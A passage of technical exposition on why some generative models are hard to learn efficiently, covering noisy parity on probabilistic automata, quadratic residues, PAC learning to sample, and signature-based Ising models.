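Even a clone with the right form and enough weights may be impossible to train in a reasonable time. Kearns and colleagues proved this for probabilistic automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states and write a symbol with each move. Such a machine can write parity with noise, the example that was easy to solve with prefix queries. It has two tracks of states, one for when the secret positions so far contain an odd number of ones and one for when they contain an even number. It switches tracks when it writes a 1 in a secret position. The track it ends on determines the last bit, which it flips with probability 0.1.

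For 100 random bits this takes about 200 states, and both drawing and scoring are fast. Suppose a learner could find an accurate evaluator from unrestricted draws. We could then take any 100 random bits and compare the evaluator's probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1. The more likely bit would almost always be the parity without the noise, so the learner would have solved a problem that researchers believe to be infeasible. An autoregressive clone always contains an evaluator, so the result applies to it directly.

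The failure would barely raise the loss. A clone that treats the last bit as a fair coin toss has a divergence of 0.37 nats, all of it from the one token that depends on the rest. Averaged over the 101 tokens, that is less than 0.004 nats per token.

That theorem leaves open whether a learner could find a generator without an evaluator. Kearns and colleagues also describe a class of targets for which this is possible. Let N be the product of two secret primes. With some probability ρ, the target outputs a random square modulo N (the remainder of a square after division by N), and otherwise a non-square of a fixed kind. None of these numbers shares a factor with N. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell the squares from the non-squares without the primes.

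To imitate this target, we store a large sample, pick one of its numbers at random and multiply it by a fresh random square modulo N. This gives a square if the stored number was a square, and a non-square if it wasn't. For N = 15, the squares are 1 and 4. Multiplying the square 4 by 4 gives 16, which leaves remainder 1, another square. Multiplying the non-square 2 by 4 gives 8, another non-square. The copy therefore produces squares at nearly the right rate, although we never find out which numbers are squares or what ρ is. An accurate evaluator would have to give squares and non-squares different probabilities whenever the target does, which would reveal which numbers are squares. An autoregressive clone is also an evaluator, so no efficient method can learn one for this target if the usual assumption about squares holds.

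Other targets are hard to learn even though both counting and sampling are easy once we know the solution set. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, consider a learner that receives random members of an unknown set from a known family and must produce an almost uniform sampler for it. If computing time is unlimited, a moderate number of examples is enough for any family that isn't too rich. An efficient learner needs more help. One sufficient combination has three parts:

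- an algorithm that finds a set in the family consistent with given members and non-members
- an approximate sampler and counter for intersections of sets in the family
- a learning algorithm that uses only estimated averages over the data, and so tolerates some noise

The intersections are necessary in general. Kalavasis and colleagues construct a family that has the first and third parts, and allows exact sampling and counting for each individual set. They prove that it has no efficient learner, assuming that a certain kind of digital signature is secure. The equivalence of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani starts from a description of the instance. A learner with only samples must find such a description or manage without one, and fast counting does not solve that problem.

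Risteski and Vuong prove the opposite kind of failure for some Ising models, where the learner receives the exact parameters as well as samples. Their models encode messages with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a new message. To generate a fresh sample, the learner would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible under a standard cryptographic assumption. Almost every output of an efficient learner therefore either matches a training example after a simple transformation or is a configuration that the target almost never produces. An efficient test can detect both cases, given the training examples.
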